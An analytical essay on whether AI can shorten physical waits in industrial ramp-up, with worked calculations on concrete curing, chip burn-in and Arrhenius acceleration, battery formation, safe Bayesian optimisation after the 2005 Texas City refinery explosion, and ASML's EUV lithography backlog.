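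Meta's *AI for American-Produced Cement and Concrete* (2026) claims that the mix reached full structural strength 43% faster than the original formula, and ENR gives that strength as 4,000 psi. Neither gives the number of days each mix took. A 43% cut in time would shorten a seven-day wait to four days, or a 28-day wait to 16. These numbers come from the owner, the supplier and a trade body that gave the mix an award, and they cover one project. The sources disagree about the project's size. ENR says the mix is in use across the whole campus, while Meta, which owns the site, mentions one support section of one building and says the mix now qualifies for use elsewhere.

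Meta says the software did not change the laboratory validation, the field trials, the engineers' sign-off or the building code. When ENR's article appeared, researchers were still waiting for the results of durability tests on samples 56 and 90 days old. AI shortened the search for a recipe, which can happen before anyone pours a floor, but it could not predict after two days how well the concrete would resist sulphates after 90 days.

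Faster-curing concrete speeds up a plant's construction more than its ramp-up, because most of the concrete has hardened before the first machine arrives. Later pours are mainly foundations for late machines and repairs to floors. If a building needs ten pours in sequence, cutting the wait after each from seven days to two would save 50 of the 70 days of waiting. The real saving would be smaller, because builders already work elsewhere on the site while a slab hardens.

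### Why new equipment has to run for a while

Burn-in looks even harder to shorten, because engineers are waiting for weak units to fail. Most products fail often when new, then rarely for a long time, then often again as they wear out. The early failures come from a minority of weak units, such as a pump with a badly seated bearing or a chip with a thin spot in its insulation. These units look the same as good ones, and the simplest way to find them is to run them all.

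Suppose one chip in 100 has a thin spot, and that such chips last 1,000 hours on average in normal use. If they fail at random, the share of weak chips still working after $t$ hours is $e^{-t/1000}$. To get rid of 95% of them, the maker has to run every chip for

$$1000 \times \ln 20 \approx 3000$$

hours, or about four months. No chipmaker could afford that, so makers run chips hot and at a raised voltage, which brings the same failures on much sooner.

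Heat is less useful for testing a whole machine because different parts tolerate different temperatures. Engineers can instead run the machine more often each day. A valve that opens 50 times a day in production opens 18,250 times a year. If technicians open it every ten seconds, it reaches that number in just over two days. This reveals faults caused by movement sooner, but a seal that slowly dries out still takes as long to do so.

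If the engineers had a complete list of the plant's faults, they would replace a bad bearing before switching on the pump, and the burn-in would be unnecessary. By that test, most of a burn-in is limited by knowledge. But however long the engineers think, they can only get that knowledge by measuring, because nothing in the plant's documents shows which bearing is bad.

Better measurement shortens the wait, but by less than one might hope, because the last few weak chips account for much of the burn-in time. Suppose an AI system can pick out half of the weak chips from their electrical readings before burn-in. To ship no more weak chips than before, the maker then has to remove 90% of the remaining weak chips during burn-in instead of 95%, which takes $\ln 10 / \ln 20$, or 77%, of the original time. If the system finds 80% of the weak chips, burn-in still takes 46% of the original time.

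### Heat in place of time

Chipmakers convert hot hours into years of use with a formula named after the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius. Many reactions that wear out a chip have to get over an energy barrier, known as the activation energy, and heat gives more atoms enough energy to do so. The formula gives the acceleration factor, the number of hours of normal use that one hour of the test represents:

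$$AF = \exp\left[\frac{E_a}{k}\left(\frac{1}{T_{\text{use}}} - \frac{1}{T_{\text{stress}}}\right)\right]$$

Here $E_a$ is the activation energy in electronvolts (eV), $k$ is Boltzmann's constant, $8.617 \times 10^{-5}$ eV per kelvin, and the temperatures are in kelvin. Take an activation energy of 0.7 eV, a chip that runs at 55°C in use, and a test at 125°C. The temperatures are 328.15 K and 398.15 K, so

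$$\frac{0.7}{8.617 \times 10^{-5}} \times \left(\frac{1}{328.15} - \frac{1}{398.15}\right) \approx 8123 \times 0.000536 \approx 4.35$$

and $e^{4.35}$ is about 78. A common life test, set out in a standard from the industry body JEDEC, runs chips for 1,000 hours at 125°C or more. By this formula those six weeks stand for 78,000 hours, or nearly nine years of use. The burn-in that would take four months in normal use takes about 38 hours.

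Concrete follows the same law. NRMCA suggests an activation energy of 42 kilojoules per mole (0.44 eV per molecule) for ordinary cement. At that value, concrete should harden about three times as fast at 40°C as at 20°C.

The answer depends heavily on the activation energy, and different kinds of wear have different ones.

| Activation energy | Acceleration factor, 55°C to 125°C | What 1,000 hours stands for |
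|---|---|---|
| 0.3 eV | 6 | 9 months |
| 0.5 eV | 22 | 2.6 years |
| 0.7 eV | 78 | 8.9 years |
| 0.9 eV | 269 | 31 years |

An engineer who assumes an activation energy of 0.7 eV for a fault when the true value is 0.5 eV will promise customers a nine-year life when the test supports less than three years. Engineers measure activation energy by running samples to failure at three or more temperatures and comparing their lifetimes. The coolest group takes the longest, but engineers can't skip it because its temperature is closest to real use.

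### More stress can break the wrong thing

More heat would shorten the test, but it can also cause failures that would not happen in use. At 250°C, with the same 0.7 eV, the acceleration factor is about 10,000, so eight hours would stand for nine years. But ordinary lead-free solder melts at about 217°C, so the test would destroy the joints that hold the chip in place, and a computer in use never gets that hot. Less obvious cases are more dangerous. A plastic can soften or a metal can start to react with its neighbour a few degrees above the planned test temperature, and engineers then redesign a part that would not have failed in use.

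Testing at constant high heat can also miss real failures. Switching a chip on and off makes its parts expand and shrink by different amounts, which slowly cracks the solder. Holding a chip at 125°C for six weeks doesn't reproduce this, so makers run separate tests that repeatedly raise and lower the temperature. Engineers developed each of these tests because they already knew about the failure it is meant to detect.

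In 2024, Intel traced crashes in two generations of its desktop processors to a clock circuit that aged too quickly under high voltage and temperature. The processors' own control code caused part of that voltage. The chips had presumably passed Intel's life tests, but in some customers' machines they ran under harsher conditions than the tests had allowed for.

AI could help by proposing failures that nobody has put on the list, or by noticing that a sample is wearing out in an unexpected way. It could also raise the chance that a new plant's chips pass the first time. Suppose a plant makes test chips as priority batches in 50 days and then puts them through the 1,000-hour test, which takes another 42 days. If each attempt has a 60% chance of passing and a failure means starting again, the plant needs 1.67 attempts on average, or 153 days. With a 90% chance, the average falls to 102 days.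 This saves 51 days, a third of the total, even though the test still takes 1,000 hours.

### The first charge of a battery

Battery production ends with a slow step, and makers have traditionally accepted that chemistry sets its length. After assembly, each lithium-ion cell gets its first charge, called formation. Lithium moves into the graphite electrode, and the liquid next to the graphite breaks down and leaves a thin film on it. The film permanently uses up some of the cell's lithium but protects the liquid from breaking down further. A poor film shortens the cell's life. Makers commonly take ten hours or more over this charge because they believe that charging slowly gives an even film and keeps metallic lithium from building up on the graphite.

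Makers then age the cells, storing them for days or weeks while monitoring their voltage. A cell with a tiny internal short circuit loses charge slightly faster than its neighbours. If a 50 amp-hour cell leaks one milliamp, it loses about 0.05% of its charge a day. Assuming its voltage falls by 10 millivolts for each 1% of charge lost, the daily drop is about half a millivolt, which a small change in room temperature could hide. After ten days the drop is about five millivolts, which is much easier to see. The length of the wait therefore depends on how precisely the factory can measure, and a more sensitive way to detect the leak would shorten it.

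During these waits, a new factory can keep making faulty cells. Fraunhofer's *Mastering Ramp-up of Battery Production* notes that staff sometimes discover a fault in the electrodes only when the cells go through formation. A factory with a capacity of 13 gigawatt-hours a year makes around 440,000 cells a day, so each day before the fault is discovered could add that many suspect cells. New battery factories commonly scrap 15% to 30% of their output in the first years. Fraunhofer estimates that each percentage point of scrap costs a 40 gigawatt-hour plant about €30,000 a day.

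In 2024, Cui, Kang and colleagues tested whether formation has to be slow. In *Data-driven analysis of battery formation reveals the role of electrode utilization in extending cycle life* (*Joule*), they put 186 cells through 62 formation recipes and then charged and discharged them until they wore out. A much higher current on the first charge lengthened the cells' lives by 50% on average and cut that charge from about ten hours to 20 minutes.

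Their explanation is that a fast first charge uses up more lithium, around 30% instead of 9%. With less lithium moving back and forth, the positive electrode works over a gentler part of its range and wears more slowly. The lost lithium can no longer store energy, so a designer may have to accept a somewhat lower capacity. The cells were also laboratory-scale, and a large car battery heats up more during a fast charge. Even so, the result contradicts the usual reason for charging slowly.

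So makers kept the ten-hour recipe because finding a better one took so long. Comparing 62 recipes requires wearing out cells made with each one, which takes months. A manufacturer that guessed wrong would discover the mistake only after selling the cells.

### Forecasting a life from its first weeks

Researchers had already found a way to avoid some of that testing. For *Data-driven prediction of battery cycle life before capacity degradation* (2019), Severson, Attia and colleagues ran 124 commercial cells to the end of their lives, which ranged from 150 to 2,300 cycles. The cells' discharge voltage changed slightly between the 10th and 100th cycles, when most had not yet lost any capacity, and cells with bigger changes had shorter lives. A simple model using data from the first 100 cycles predicted total life with an error of about 9%.

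A year later, Attia, Grover and colleagues (2020) used the forecasts in *Closed-loop optimization of fast-charging protocols for batteries with machine learning* to search 224 ten-minute charging recipes for the one that would wear a cell out least. Software forecast each tested cell's life from its first 100 cycles and used the forecasts to choose which recipes to test next. The search took 16 days, whereas testing every recipe until the cells wore out would have taken more than 500.

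Later work has gone further. In *Discovery Learning predicts battery cycle life from minimal experiments*, a 2025 preprint, Zhang and colleagues trained a method only on public data from small cylindrical cells, and it predicted the average lives of large industrial pouch cells of various designs with an error of about 7%. If that holds up in other factories, a maker could use the industry's existing records to estimate how long a new cell will last.

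### The shortcut needs its own test

The battery results suggest that some physical time constants are long only because knowledge is missing. Ten hours of formation and 500 days of cycling both seemed to be fixed by the chemistry until somebody found a faster way. These results don't show that every time constant can be shortened like this, even by a very capable AI.

But each of these shortcuts depends on a full-length test. Severson and colleagues could link the early voltage signal to a cell's life only because they had run 124 cells to failure. Cui and colleagues wore out their cells too. An AI system that proposes a new early sign cannot find out whether it predicts anything until some cells have failed, unless existing records contain both the sign and the outcome.

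Old records can remove the wait for test results, as the stored blood samples did for HIV research. If a concrete supplier has kept the results of thousands of strength tests, or a battery maker has years of returned cells, AI can test a new forecast against them in an afternoon. These records help less after the materials change, as Baten and colleagues concede for their concrete model.

A forecast also covers only the kinds of failure in its data. Some cells lose capacity steadily for hundreds of cycles and then drop off sharply, and a model trained only on cells that never did this is unlikely to predict it. Likewise, a forecast based only on rapid cycling doesn't cover damage that occurs while a battery sits idle. A laboratory can put a cell through 1,000 cycles in a few months, but a car battery also ages while parked over ten years.

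A plant can at least run the full test alongside its normal work. For example, a factory that wants to adopt the 20-minute first charge and needs 1,000 cycles of evidence, at five cycles a day, could keep using the slow recipe for the 200 days of the test and then switch. The test would not delay the factory, but most of the ramp-up may be over before the faster recipe is available. A second factory making the same cell could use the faster recipe from its first day. If the company has changed the cell in the meantime, it may have to start the test again.

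### How much of each wait could go

The ranges below assume that AI does the thinking and that customers and regulators accept sound evidence.

| Wait | Possible cut | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Concrete, before light loads on a slab that the ground supports | 50% to 85% | Minnesota's experience of one day, against two to seven |
| Concrete, before full design strength | 0% to 43% | The top figure is Meta's claim for one floor |
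| Burn-in | 25% to 55% | The invented chip example, with 50% to 80% of weak units found in advance |
| Chip life test and any repeats | 0% to 33% | Fewer failed attempts, with the same 1,000 hours for each |
| Battery formation and ageing | 3% to 45% | Depends mostly on detecting leaks sooner |

The battery range assumes a baseline of two days of formation and 12 of ageing. The 20-minute charge alone saves under ten hours of those 14 days, or about 3%. If the factory could also halve the time it takes to detect cells that leak current, it would save more than six days in total. A better way of measuring leakage current would therefore shorten the schedule much more than the 20-minute charge does.

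## Testing the limits of safe operation

A battery maker can try a faster charging recipe on a few cells, because a bad recipe only spoils those cells. Most wrong settings in a chip factory only ruin wafers, though some of the gases it uses are toxic or catch fire in air. A bad setting in a chemical plant can kill people, so engineers have to raise output in steps. The best evidence on the delay this causes therefore comes from refineries and chemical plants.

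The safe operating envelope is the range of conditions in which engineers know a plant runs without danger or damage. It includes limits on pressure, temperature and liquid level, and often on how quickly they may change. A plant that liquefies natural gas, for example, cools it to about −162°C. The equipment's metal shrinks as it cools, and if one part cools much faster than its neighbour, the joint between them can crack.

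In a new plant, the limits come from design calculations, which assume that the pipes are clear, the instruments are accurate and the builders followed the drawings. Nobody has yet checked these assumptions on the real equipment, so operators start well within the limits, perhaps at half the planned flow. They hold the plant there while they look for leaks and vibration and compare the readings with the calculations. If they find no problems, they raise the flow and hold again.

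### How dangerous start-ups are

The U.S. Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) quotes an estimate that accidents happen five times more often during start-up than in normal operation. The estimate comes from a 1995 book by the Center for Chemical Process Safety, an industry body, and is based on loss data from 1992. In 1996 the oil company Amoco analysed 15 years of its own records and found that incidents were ten times more likely during start-ups, according to CSB's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007).

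Another common claim is that half of all refinery incidents happen during start-ups, shutdowns and other rare events. The CSB takes this figure from *Tame Your Transient Operations*, a 2010 article in Chemical Processing. LNS Research's *Why 10% of Your Operations Cause 50% of Your Safety Incidents* says newer data to confirm it are not readily available. If plants spend 10% of their time in such periods, the claim implies an hourly incident rate nine times the rate in normal operation, which is close to Amoco's result.

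Start-up accidents may be a small share of major accidents but unusually deadly. CCPS's *Startup Hazards* (2005) reports that, of 38 major accidents CSB had investigated since 1998, only three happened while operators were starting up a continuous process, although a few others happened in batch plants or after power cuts. Those three killed 22 people and injured more than 170. These figures are hard to reconcile with a claim, which CSB also repeats, that most accidents happen during start-up.

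These figures mostly describe old plants restarting after a shutdown. A new plant's first start-up is probably no safer. CCPS blames the danger on inexact instructions, inexperienced operators, valves in the wrong position, new equipment and pressure to hurry, and a new plant is likely to have most of these problems. Risk assessments often miss these problems. *Performing HAZOP of Startup/Shutdown Procedures*, a 2013 conference abstract, notes that most assessments cover only normal operation.

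### Texas City, 2005

On 23 March 2005, operators at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, were restarting a unit after a month of maintenance and filling a 170-foot tower that separates lighter from heavier hydrocarbons. The procedure called for liquid to flow out of the bottom into storage, but the operator at the control board understood that he should keep the outlet valve closed. For over three hours, liquid went in and almost none came out.

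The tower's level gauge covered only a five-foot span near the bottom. The night crew had already filled the tower beyond that span, as crews usually did because the level tended to drop during start-up. As the level rose that morning, the gauge reading slowly fell.

| Time | Level on the gauge | Actual level |
|---|---|---|
| 11:16 a.m. | 8.65 feet | 67 feet |
| 11:50 a.m. | 8.4 feet | 98 feet |
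| 12:42 p.m. | 8 feet | 140 feet |
| 1:04 p.m. | 7.9 feet | 158 feet |

At 1:14 p.m., liquid spilled over the top of the tower into a pipe that ran down to the relief valves. The valves opened and sent it to a drum with a stack open to the air. Liquid shot out of the stack and evaporated, and the vapor exploded at 1:20. The explosion killed 15 people, all in or near temporary trailers close to the drum, and injured 180.

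None of the operators knew the tower was overfilling. A second high-level alarm failed to sound, and the glass for viewing the liquid level had been too dirty to read for years. Inflow and outflow appeared on separate screens, and the outflow meter read about 4,100 barrels a day even with the valve shut. The crew blamed the rise in pressure on overheating, which had happened in earlier start-ups. BP's list of safe limits for the unit did not include one for the liquid level in this tower.

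The operators could have detected the danger by subtracting the metered outflow from the metered inflow, but nobody did. Liquid entered at about 20,000 barrels a day, so about 2,600 barrels went in between the restart at 9:51 and 12:59, when liquid began to leave. Even after subtracting the false outflow reading, the operators would have found more than 2,000 extra barrels in a unit whose gauge showed a falling level. An AI system, or a much simpler program, could have compared the two meters and raised the alarm within the first hour.

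BP had also planned checks that might have prevented the accident, but its staff skipped them to save time. Supervisors knew that the level gauge needed repair but postponed it until after the start-up because it did not fit the schedule. The day before, a supervisor stopped technicians from testing the alarms because the unit was about to start. The accident cost BP more than $1.5 billion. It is therefore strong evidence for doing the checks, but it doesn't show that engineers need to take many small steps once the checks are done.

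### SafeOpt: choosing the next step

Engineers have traditionally used judgement to decide how far to go at each step. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduced SafeOpt, a safe Bayesian optimisation algorithm that makes this decision. Like the software that chooses trials in a fab, it uses a model of earlier results, but it picks only settings it can show to be safe. Sui and colleagues tested it on invented functions, film ratings and data from rats with spinal injuries, but engineers at a plant face the same problem.

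SafeOpt works as follows:

1. The user supplies at least one setting that is known to be safe, the limit that the result must clear, and the fastest rate at which the result can change from one setting to the next.
2. The model gives a best estimate of the result at every setting, with upper and lower bounds. The bounds are close together near settings that the user has tried and far apart elsewhere.
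3. The algorithm adds a new setting to the safe set only if the lower bound at a setting already in the set, minus the largest possible change between the two, still clears the limit.
4. Within the safe set, it considers settings that might be the best and settings whose results might let the set grow. It tries whichever of these has the widest bounds, updates the model and repeats.

In symbols, a new setting $x'$ joins the safe set if some safe setting $x$ satisfies

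$$\ell(x) - L\,d(x,x') \ge h$$

where $\ell(x)$ is the lower bound, $L$ the fastest rate of change, $d(x,x')$ the distance between the settings, and $h$ the limit. A bolder version also accepts a new setting if the model's lower bound at that setting clears the limit.

Sui and colleagues prove that, if the user's inputs are right, SafeOpt very probably never tries an unsafe setting and ends up close to the best setting it can reach safely. That may not be the best setting overall, because an unsafe range may lie between the two. Large turbines, for example, shake violently at certain speeds, and operators run through those speeds quickly on the way up. An algorithm that moves only through safe settings could never get past those speeds.

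*Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (2018) changes the order of the work by first enlarging the safe set and only then looking for the best setting inside it. Engineers commissioning a plant do much the same when they bring it up to full load before tuning its yield and costs.

### What a better model is worth

A reactor with one setting, its load, shows how the model affects the size of the steps. All the numbers are invented. The reactor's wall must stay below 500°C. At 50% load the wall is at 380°C, and the reading could be wrong by 5°C. The engineers assume that each extra percentage point of load adds at most 5°C, so the largest safe step is

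$$\frac{500 - 380 - 5}{5} = 23$$

points. In fact each point adds only 2°C, so at 73% load the wall reaches 426°C. The engineers then repeat the calculation.

| Load | Wall temperature | Largest safe step |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 380°C | 23 points |
| 73% | 426°C | 13.8 points |
| 87% | 454°C | 8.3 points |
| 95% | 470°C | 5 points |
| 100% | 480°C | |

Reaching full load takes four steps, which get smaller as the wall gets closer to its limit. Suppose a detailed simulation, or records from an identical plant, had shown that each percentage point of load raises the wall temperature by at most 2.5°C. The first step could then be 46 points, to 96% load, and the second would reach 100%.

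Suppose a cooling pipe in this plant is half blocked, so each percentage point of load above 50% adds 4°C to the wall temperature. The engineers with the cautious assumption go to 73% and find the wall at 472°C instead of the design value of 426°C, so they stop and look for the cause. The engineers who trusted the better model go straight to 96%, where the wall would settle at 564°C, well over the limit. The healthy plant and the blocked one give the same reading at 50% load, so the engineers can't tell which one they have until they raise the load.

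### When the error bounds are wrong

SafeOpt has a similar weakness. Its proof requires the user to know a bound on how irregular the unknown function is, as measured by its RKHS norm. According to *PACSBO* (2024), the algorithm may be overly cautious if the assumed bound is too high and may try unsafe settings if it is too low.

Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, found that the original error bounds can be so cautious that the algorithm never moves from its starting point. Every implementation they knew of had therefore replaced them with a rule of thumb, such as two standard deviations either side of the estimate. When they ran SafeOpt with this rule 10,000 times on an invented function, it broke the safety limit in 2,862 runs. We can't tell from one invented function how often this would happen in real plants. But the model suited the function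 and the noise was well behaved, and neither may be true in a new plant.

In a 2025 paper for control engineers, Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe conclude that nobody can yet derive the required bound from ordinary engineering knowledge. Their alternative, LoSBO, needs only the fastest rate of change and the largest measurement error, the two numbers from the reactor example. Engineers can get the rate from physics or a detailed simulation. They can't safely learn it from trials on the plant, because those trials would already have to be safe. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) instead estimates the RKHS norm from data, with a proof of safety that still rests on assumptions about the function.

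Process engineers have begun to test related methods. *A human-in-the-loop Bayesian optimization framework for constraint-aware bioprocess development* (2026) reviews one called ARRTOC, which picks operating points that stay within limits even if the control system slightly misses its targets. In case studies that included a bioreactor and an evaporator, it raised profit by up to 50% over ordinary optimisation and broke limits much less often. Another method, tested on a photobioreactor, also broke fewer limits than the methods it was compared with. Such reductions are useful when a violation spoils a batch, but may not be enough when a violation can cause an explosion.

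This is still far from showing that learned models can bring a new plant safely up to full load. Some recent work is in fields where mistakes do little harm. *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2026), for example, applies the method to mobile phone networks, where a bad setting means poorer coverage.

### Waiting for the plant to settle

Each step takes time partly because the plant responds slowly. After a change in load, a large vessel may need hours to reach its new temperature, so early readings are misleading. In a simple model, the share of the change complete after $t$ hours is $1 - e^{-t/\tau}$, where $\tau$ is the plant's time constant. If $\tau$ is four hours, 63% of the change is complete after four hours and 95% after 12.

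Texas City shows how misleading a slow response can be. The operators had made the right correction. By 1:02 p.m. liquid was leaving the tower as fast as it entered, and soon it was leaving faster. But the liquid was still heating up and expanding, so the level kept rising until it spilled over at 1:14 p.m.

AI can forecast a vessel's final temperature from the early readings, though it can't make the vessel heat up faster within its limits. With a time constant of four hours, 39% of the temperature change happens in the first two hours, so dividing the change so far by 0.39 gives the total change. This also multiplies any error in the reading by about 2.5, so an error of 5°C becomes 13°C. Far from the limit, saving ten hours is worth the larger error, but close to it the engineers would do better to wait. The forecast assumes that they know the time constant and that no slower process, such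 as dirt building up in a pipe, is affecting the temperature.

### Learning about the plant as built

Engineers also add steps because they are uncertain about their model, and this is where AI could save the most. It could combine the physics with records from similar plants to work out how fast each temperature and pressure can change. A company building its fifth identical plant could start with a very good model based on how the first four behaved.

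The model still has to match the plant as built. Even for existing plants, the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE, 2020) advises companies to record the state of the equipment before a restart, including valve positions and possible corrosion, and to compare it with the state their plans assume. AI could help by checking photographs and instrument readings against the drawings. But a camera outside a pipe can't show a blockage inside it, so in the reactor example somebody would have to measure the flow or raise the load.

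### Convincing other people

Some checks exist because people other than the plant's engineers want proof. For BP's pre-start safety review, a technical team had to check the safety equipment, alarms, instruments, procedures and training, and senior managers had to sign off before the unit could start. In Texas City, the coordinator responsible did not know that the review was required for this start-up, so nobody held it. A trainee, on his supervisor's orders, initialled steps on the start-up procedure without knowing whether anyone had done them.

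AI could make these reviews much faster and harder to fake. It could compare each signature with maintenance records and instrument data, and block an alarm from being marked as tested without a record of the test. The CSB found that BP's staff signed off the control valves as working even though operators had reported that one did not move. A program could catch a contradiction like that in seconds, but a technician would still have to repair the valve.

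Once the plant is running, the owner usually wants a guarantee run, also called an acceptance run or performance test. The contractor runs the plant for an agreed period to show that it reaches the promised output and quality without using too much energy or raw material. Insurers and lenders may also want to see the result before they accept the plant as finished. If the contract requires 72 hours, a better model can't shorten the run, but it can make failure less likely. The owner can usually sell what the plant makes during the run, so the test delays the contractor's final payment more than it delays production.

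As a rough estimate for the reactor, if the engineers wait 12 hours at each load, the cautious plan's five waits take 60 hours. The plan with the better model has three waits, which take 36 hours, a saving of 40%. With a 72-hour guarantee run included, the total falls from 132 hours to 108, or 18%. Real plants take much longer because they have many limits to test and often stop for repairs between steps. Reaching full load in fewer steps doesn't remove those repairs.

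### Can a good enough model replace the steps?

If a model predicts every reading correctly, the intermediate steps of a ramp-up produce no new information. They also keep the plant in its most dangerous phase for longer, and some equipment runs badly at part load. Engineers already trust calculations for things they never test, such as whether a tower will survive the strongest wind in a century. On this view, stepwise testing compensates for poor models, and plants should need less of it as the models improve.

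The argument on the other side is that some mistakes are irreversible. Suppose that jumping straight to full load saves two days, each worth $1 million, and that a failure would cost as much as Texas City did. The jump pays only if it adds less than

$$\frac{\$2 \text{ million}}{\$1{,}500 \text{ million}} \approx \frac{1}{750}$$

to the chance of such an accident, and this counts the 15 deaths as costing nothing beyond BP's financial loss. The model may well be that reliable, but proving it is very hard. To be 95% confident that the risk is below 1 in 750 from experience alone, engineers would need about 2,250 jumps without an accident. No company builds that many plants of one design.

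The second argument is much stronger for errors that can wreck a plant, because the steps cost little compared with the loss. It is weaker when a mistake only stops the plant for a few hours. If the worst outcome were a $10 million repair, saving the same two days would justify a 20% risk.

A better model can also turn some irreversible errors into reversible ones. In the reactor with the blocked pipe, the wall has a four-hour time constant, so after a jump to 96% load it would take almost four hours to get within 5°C of its limit. A program that compared each reading with its forecast would detect a gap of about 11°C after half an hour, twice the possible error, and the operators could reduce the load long before the wall was in danger. This works only if the reaction is slow and the thermometer is right. A runaway reaction can be too fast for any operator to stop, and at Texas City the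 crew watched a wrong reading for three hours.

Engineers who want to take larger steps should first test the sensors and automatic shutdown systems. The tower at Texas City had no automatic device to stop the inflow when the level got too high. Once technicians have shown that such a device works on the real equipment, an error in the model is much more likely to delay the work by a day than to destroy the plant, so engineers can rely more on the model when they choose the next load.

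## Equipment lead times

Engineers can't start bringing a machine up to full load until it is on site, and the lead time for specialised equipment can be well over a year. A quoted lead time usually ends at delivery, but the full wait has six parts and lasts until the machine does production work.

| Part | What happens | What sets its length |
|---|---|---|
| Queue | The order waits behind earlier ones | Orders ahead, and the supplier's output |
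| Parts | The supplier makes or buys the components | The slowest component |
| Build | Workers assemble and test the machine | Labour, floor space and test time |
| Shipping | The machine travels to the plant | Distance, and whether it goes by air or sea |
| Installation | Technicians put it in place and connect it | Skilled people and a finished building |
| Qualification | Engineers show that it makes good product | The plant's trial runs |

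Some of these delays overlap. A supplier confident of its orders can buy slow components in advance, so that they arrive while the customer is still in the queue. If it waits for a firm order before buying them, the customer has to wait for the parts as well.

### How long is the queue?

If the supplier fills orders in turn, the time a new order spends in the queue is

$$\text{waiting time} = \frac{\text{orders ahead}}{\text{output rate}}$$

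If a supplier makes 10 machines a year and already has orders for 30, a new customer waits three years, even when each machine takes only a month to build.

ASML makes the lithography machines that print circuit patterns on wafers. According to its *Strategic report* for 2025, it ended the year with €38.8 billion in unfilled orders and sold €24.5 billion of machines that year. The backlog equalled about 19 months of machine sales at the 2025 rate.

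The real wait was probably shorter, because output is rising. Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026) gives expected total sales of €44 billion to €45 billion for 2026, about 36% more than in 2025. If machine sales grow at the same rate, ASML could clear the backlog in 14 months.

Some of the backlog also reflects delivery dates that customers chose, since a chipmaker that orders a machine for an unfinished building is not yet waiting for ASML. Futurum's *ASML Q4 FY 2025 Earnings* reports that most orders from the last quarter of 2025 were for delivery in 2027, and that 2026 shipments would come mostly in the second half, partly because customers' clean rooms were not ready.

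Longer lead times also increase suppliers' backlogs. A chipmaker that buys ten machines a year needs ten on order at any time if the wait is one year and 20 if it is two, so the backlog doubles even though its yearly purchases haven't changed. According to Tom's Hardware, some of ASML's customers already want to place orders for 2030. A supplier can't easily tell how much of such a backlog comes from growing demand and how much from customers securing a place in the queue, which makes it harder to decide whether to build another factory.

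### One machine in detail

The newest chips need machines that print with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and ASML is the only company that makes them. In the third quarter of 2026 it sold 17 for €4.1 billion, or about €240 million each. It recorded sales of 48 in 2025, up from 44 in 2024. Four of the 48 were a newer type that prints finer detail. In July 2026, ASML estimated its capacity for the older type at around 65 machines for the year (ASML, 2026).

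Commonly quoted figures for an EUV machine are a lead time of 12 to 18 months and an assembly time of four to five months, or seven to nine months including installation in the fab.

| Stage | Months |
|---|---|
| Queue, and waiting for parts | 10.5 |
| Assembly and factory tests | 4.5 |
| Shipping and installation | 3.5 |
| Total, before qualification | 18.5 |

By these figures, 70% of the 15 months before delivery pass before anybody starts to assemble the machine.

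The queue has since grown. In July 2026, Euronext reported a statement by Christophe Fouquet, ASML's chief executive, that customers had already booked nearly all of the expanded EUV capacity through 2027. ASML planned 30% more capacity for 2027, which is about 85 machines. With half of the 2026 output still to come, a new customer in July had about 117 machines ahead of it:

$$\frac{65}{2} + 65 \times 1.3 \approx 117$$

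Those would take almost 22 months at 65 a year and 18 months at the planned faster rate, so the expansion would save the new customer about four months. By October, Fouquet had acknowledged that supply would fall short of demand in 2027 and 2028, according to Khaleej Times' *ASML's 'sold out' outlook forces investors to look beyond demand* (2026). Some customers without a reservation may therefore have to wait until 2029.

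The factory space ASML needs depends on how many machines it has in assembly at once, which is its output rate multiplied by the assembly time. At 65 machines a year and 4.5 months each, that is about 24. ASML planned to reach 110 a year by 2028, which would put 41 in assembly at once at the same assembly time, and Khaleej Times reports that it is considering about a dozen more a year. But the first phase of its new site in Eindhoven will not open before 2029. If ASML had room for only 24 machines, it would have to assemble each one in 2.7 months to reach 110 a year. It may have room for more, but it also plans to shorten assembly times.

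ASML normally tests each machine at its own factory, takes it apart for shipping and reassembles it at the customer's fab. For some customers, it now does part of the final testing at the fab instead, so the machine leaves the factory sooner and makes room for the next one.

Faster assembly raises output only if assembly is the slowest step. The annual report identifies a different limit, the capacity of Carl Zeiss SMT, the German company that is ASML's only supplier of lenses and mirrors. But in October, Fouquet told investors that Zeiss was not holding ASML back. Zeiss may have caught up in the meantime. A blog post on longform.social says ASML's loans to Zeiss for expanding capacity rose from €1.4 billion at the end of 2024 to €1.9 billion at the end of 2025. The accounts may also differ because companies tend to list every possible danger in the risk section of an annual report, while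 a chief executive has a reason to reassure investors. An outsider can't easily tell which step was slowest.

### Capacity that suppliers chose not to build

ASML could have afforded to expand sooner. In 2025, it cut its spending on property, equipment and similar assets from €2.1 billion to €1.6 billion and raised its spending on share buybacks from €0.5 billion to €5.9 billion. In January 2026, it announced a new programme to buy back up to €12 billion of shares by the end of 2028 (ASML, 2026).

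ASML is cautious about expanding because, according to its annual report, it and its suppliers would be left with overcapacity and investment losses if they built for demand that did not come. That fear was reasonable in 2025, when tariffs and export controls had made some customers careful with their spending and ASML's sales of lithography machines of all kinds had fallen from 449 in 2023 to 327.

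Demand then changed faster than ASML could adapt. In January 2026, ASML (2026) reported record orders, because many customers had become more confident that demand for AI chips would last. Futurum's note on those results quotes ASML as saying it had "plenty of time" to deal with demand for 2027. Nine months later, ASML expected to fall short of that demand.

This shows that neither a lack of money nor a lack of engineering knowledge explains the shortage. ASML was already building EUV machines, so it knew how to build more. The evidence does not prove that ASML turned down a particular EUV expansion, because capital spending also falls when a large building project ends, and the total covers every product the company makes.

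Memory chip makers are a clearer case. Their market slumped severely in 2023, and ASML describes the capacity they added afterwards as moderate. When AI companies began buying far more memory, supply fell short, and by the end of 2025 prices were at their highest in at least a decade.

A simple example shows why a sensible supplier might hold back. Suppose an extra production line costs €600 million. If demand lasts, it earns €300 million a year for five years, for a profit of €900 million. If demand fades before the line opens, the supplier loses the €600 million. Building is worthwhile only if the chance $p$ that demand lasts satisfies

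$$900p > 600(1-p)$$

which means a chance above 40%. A supplier that puts the chance at 30% will not build, even though its customers are asking for machines today.

If customers pay €300 million in advance, which the supplier keeps if they cancel, its possible loss halves and building becomes worthwhile at any chance of demand above 25%. The supplier that put the chance at 30% would now build, though it has learned nothing new about demand. According to Khaleej Times, ASML has begun to ask for sizeable down payments on orders.

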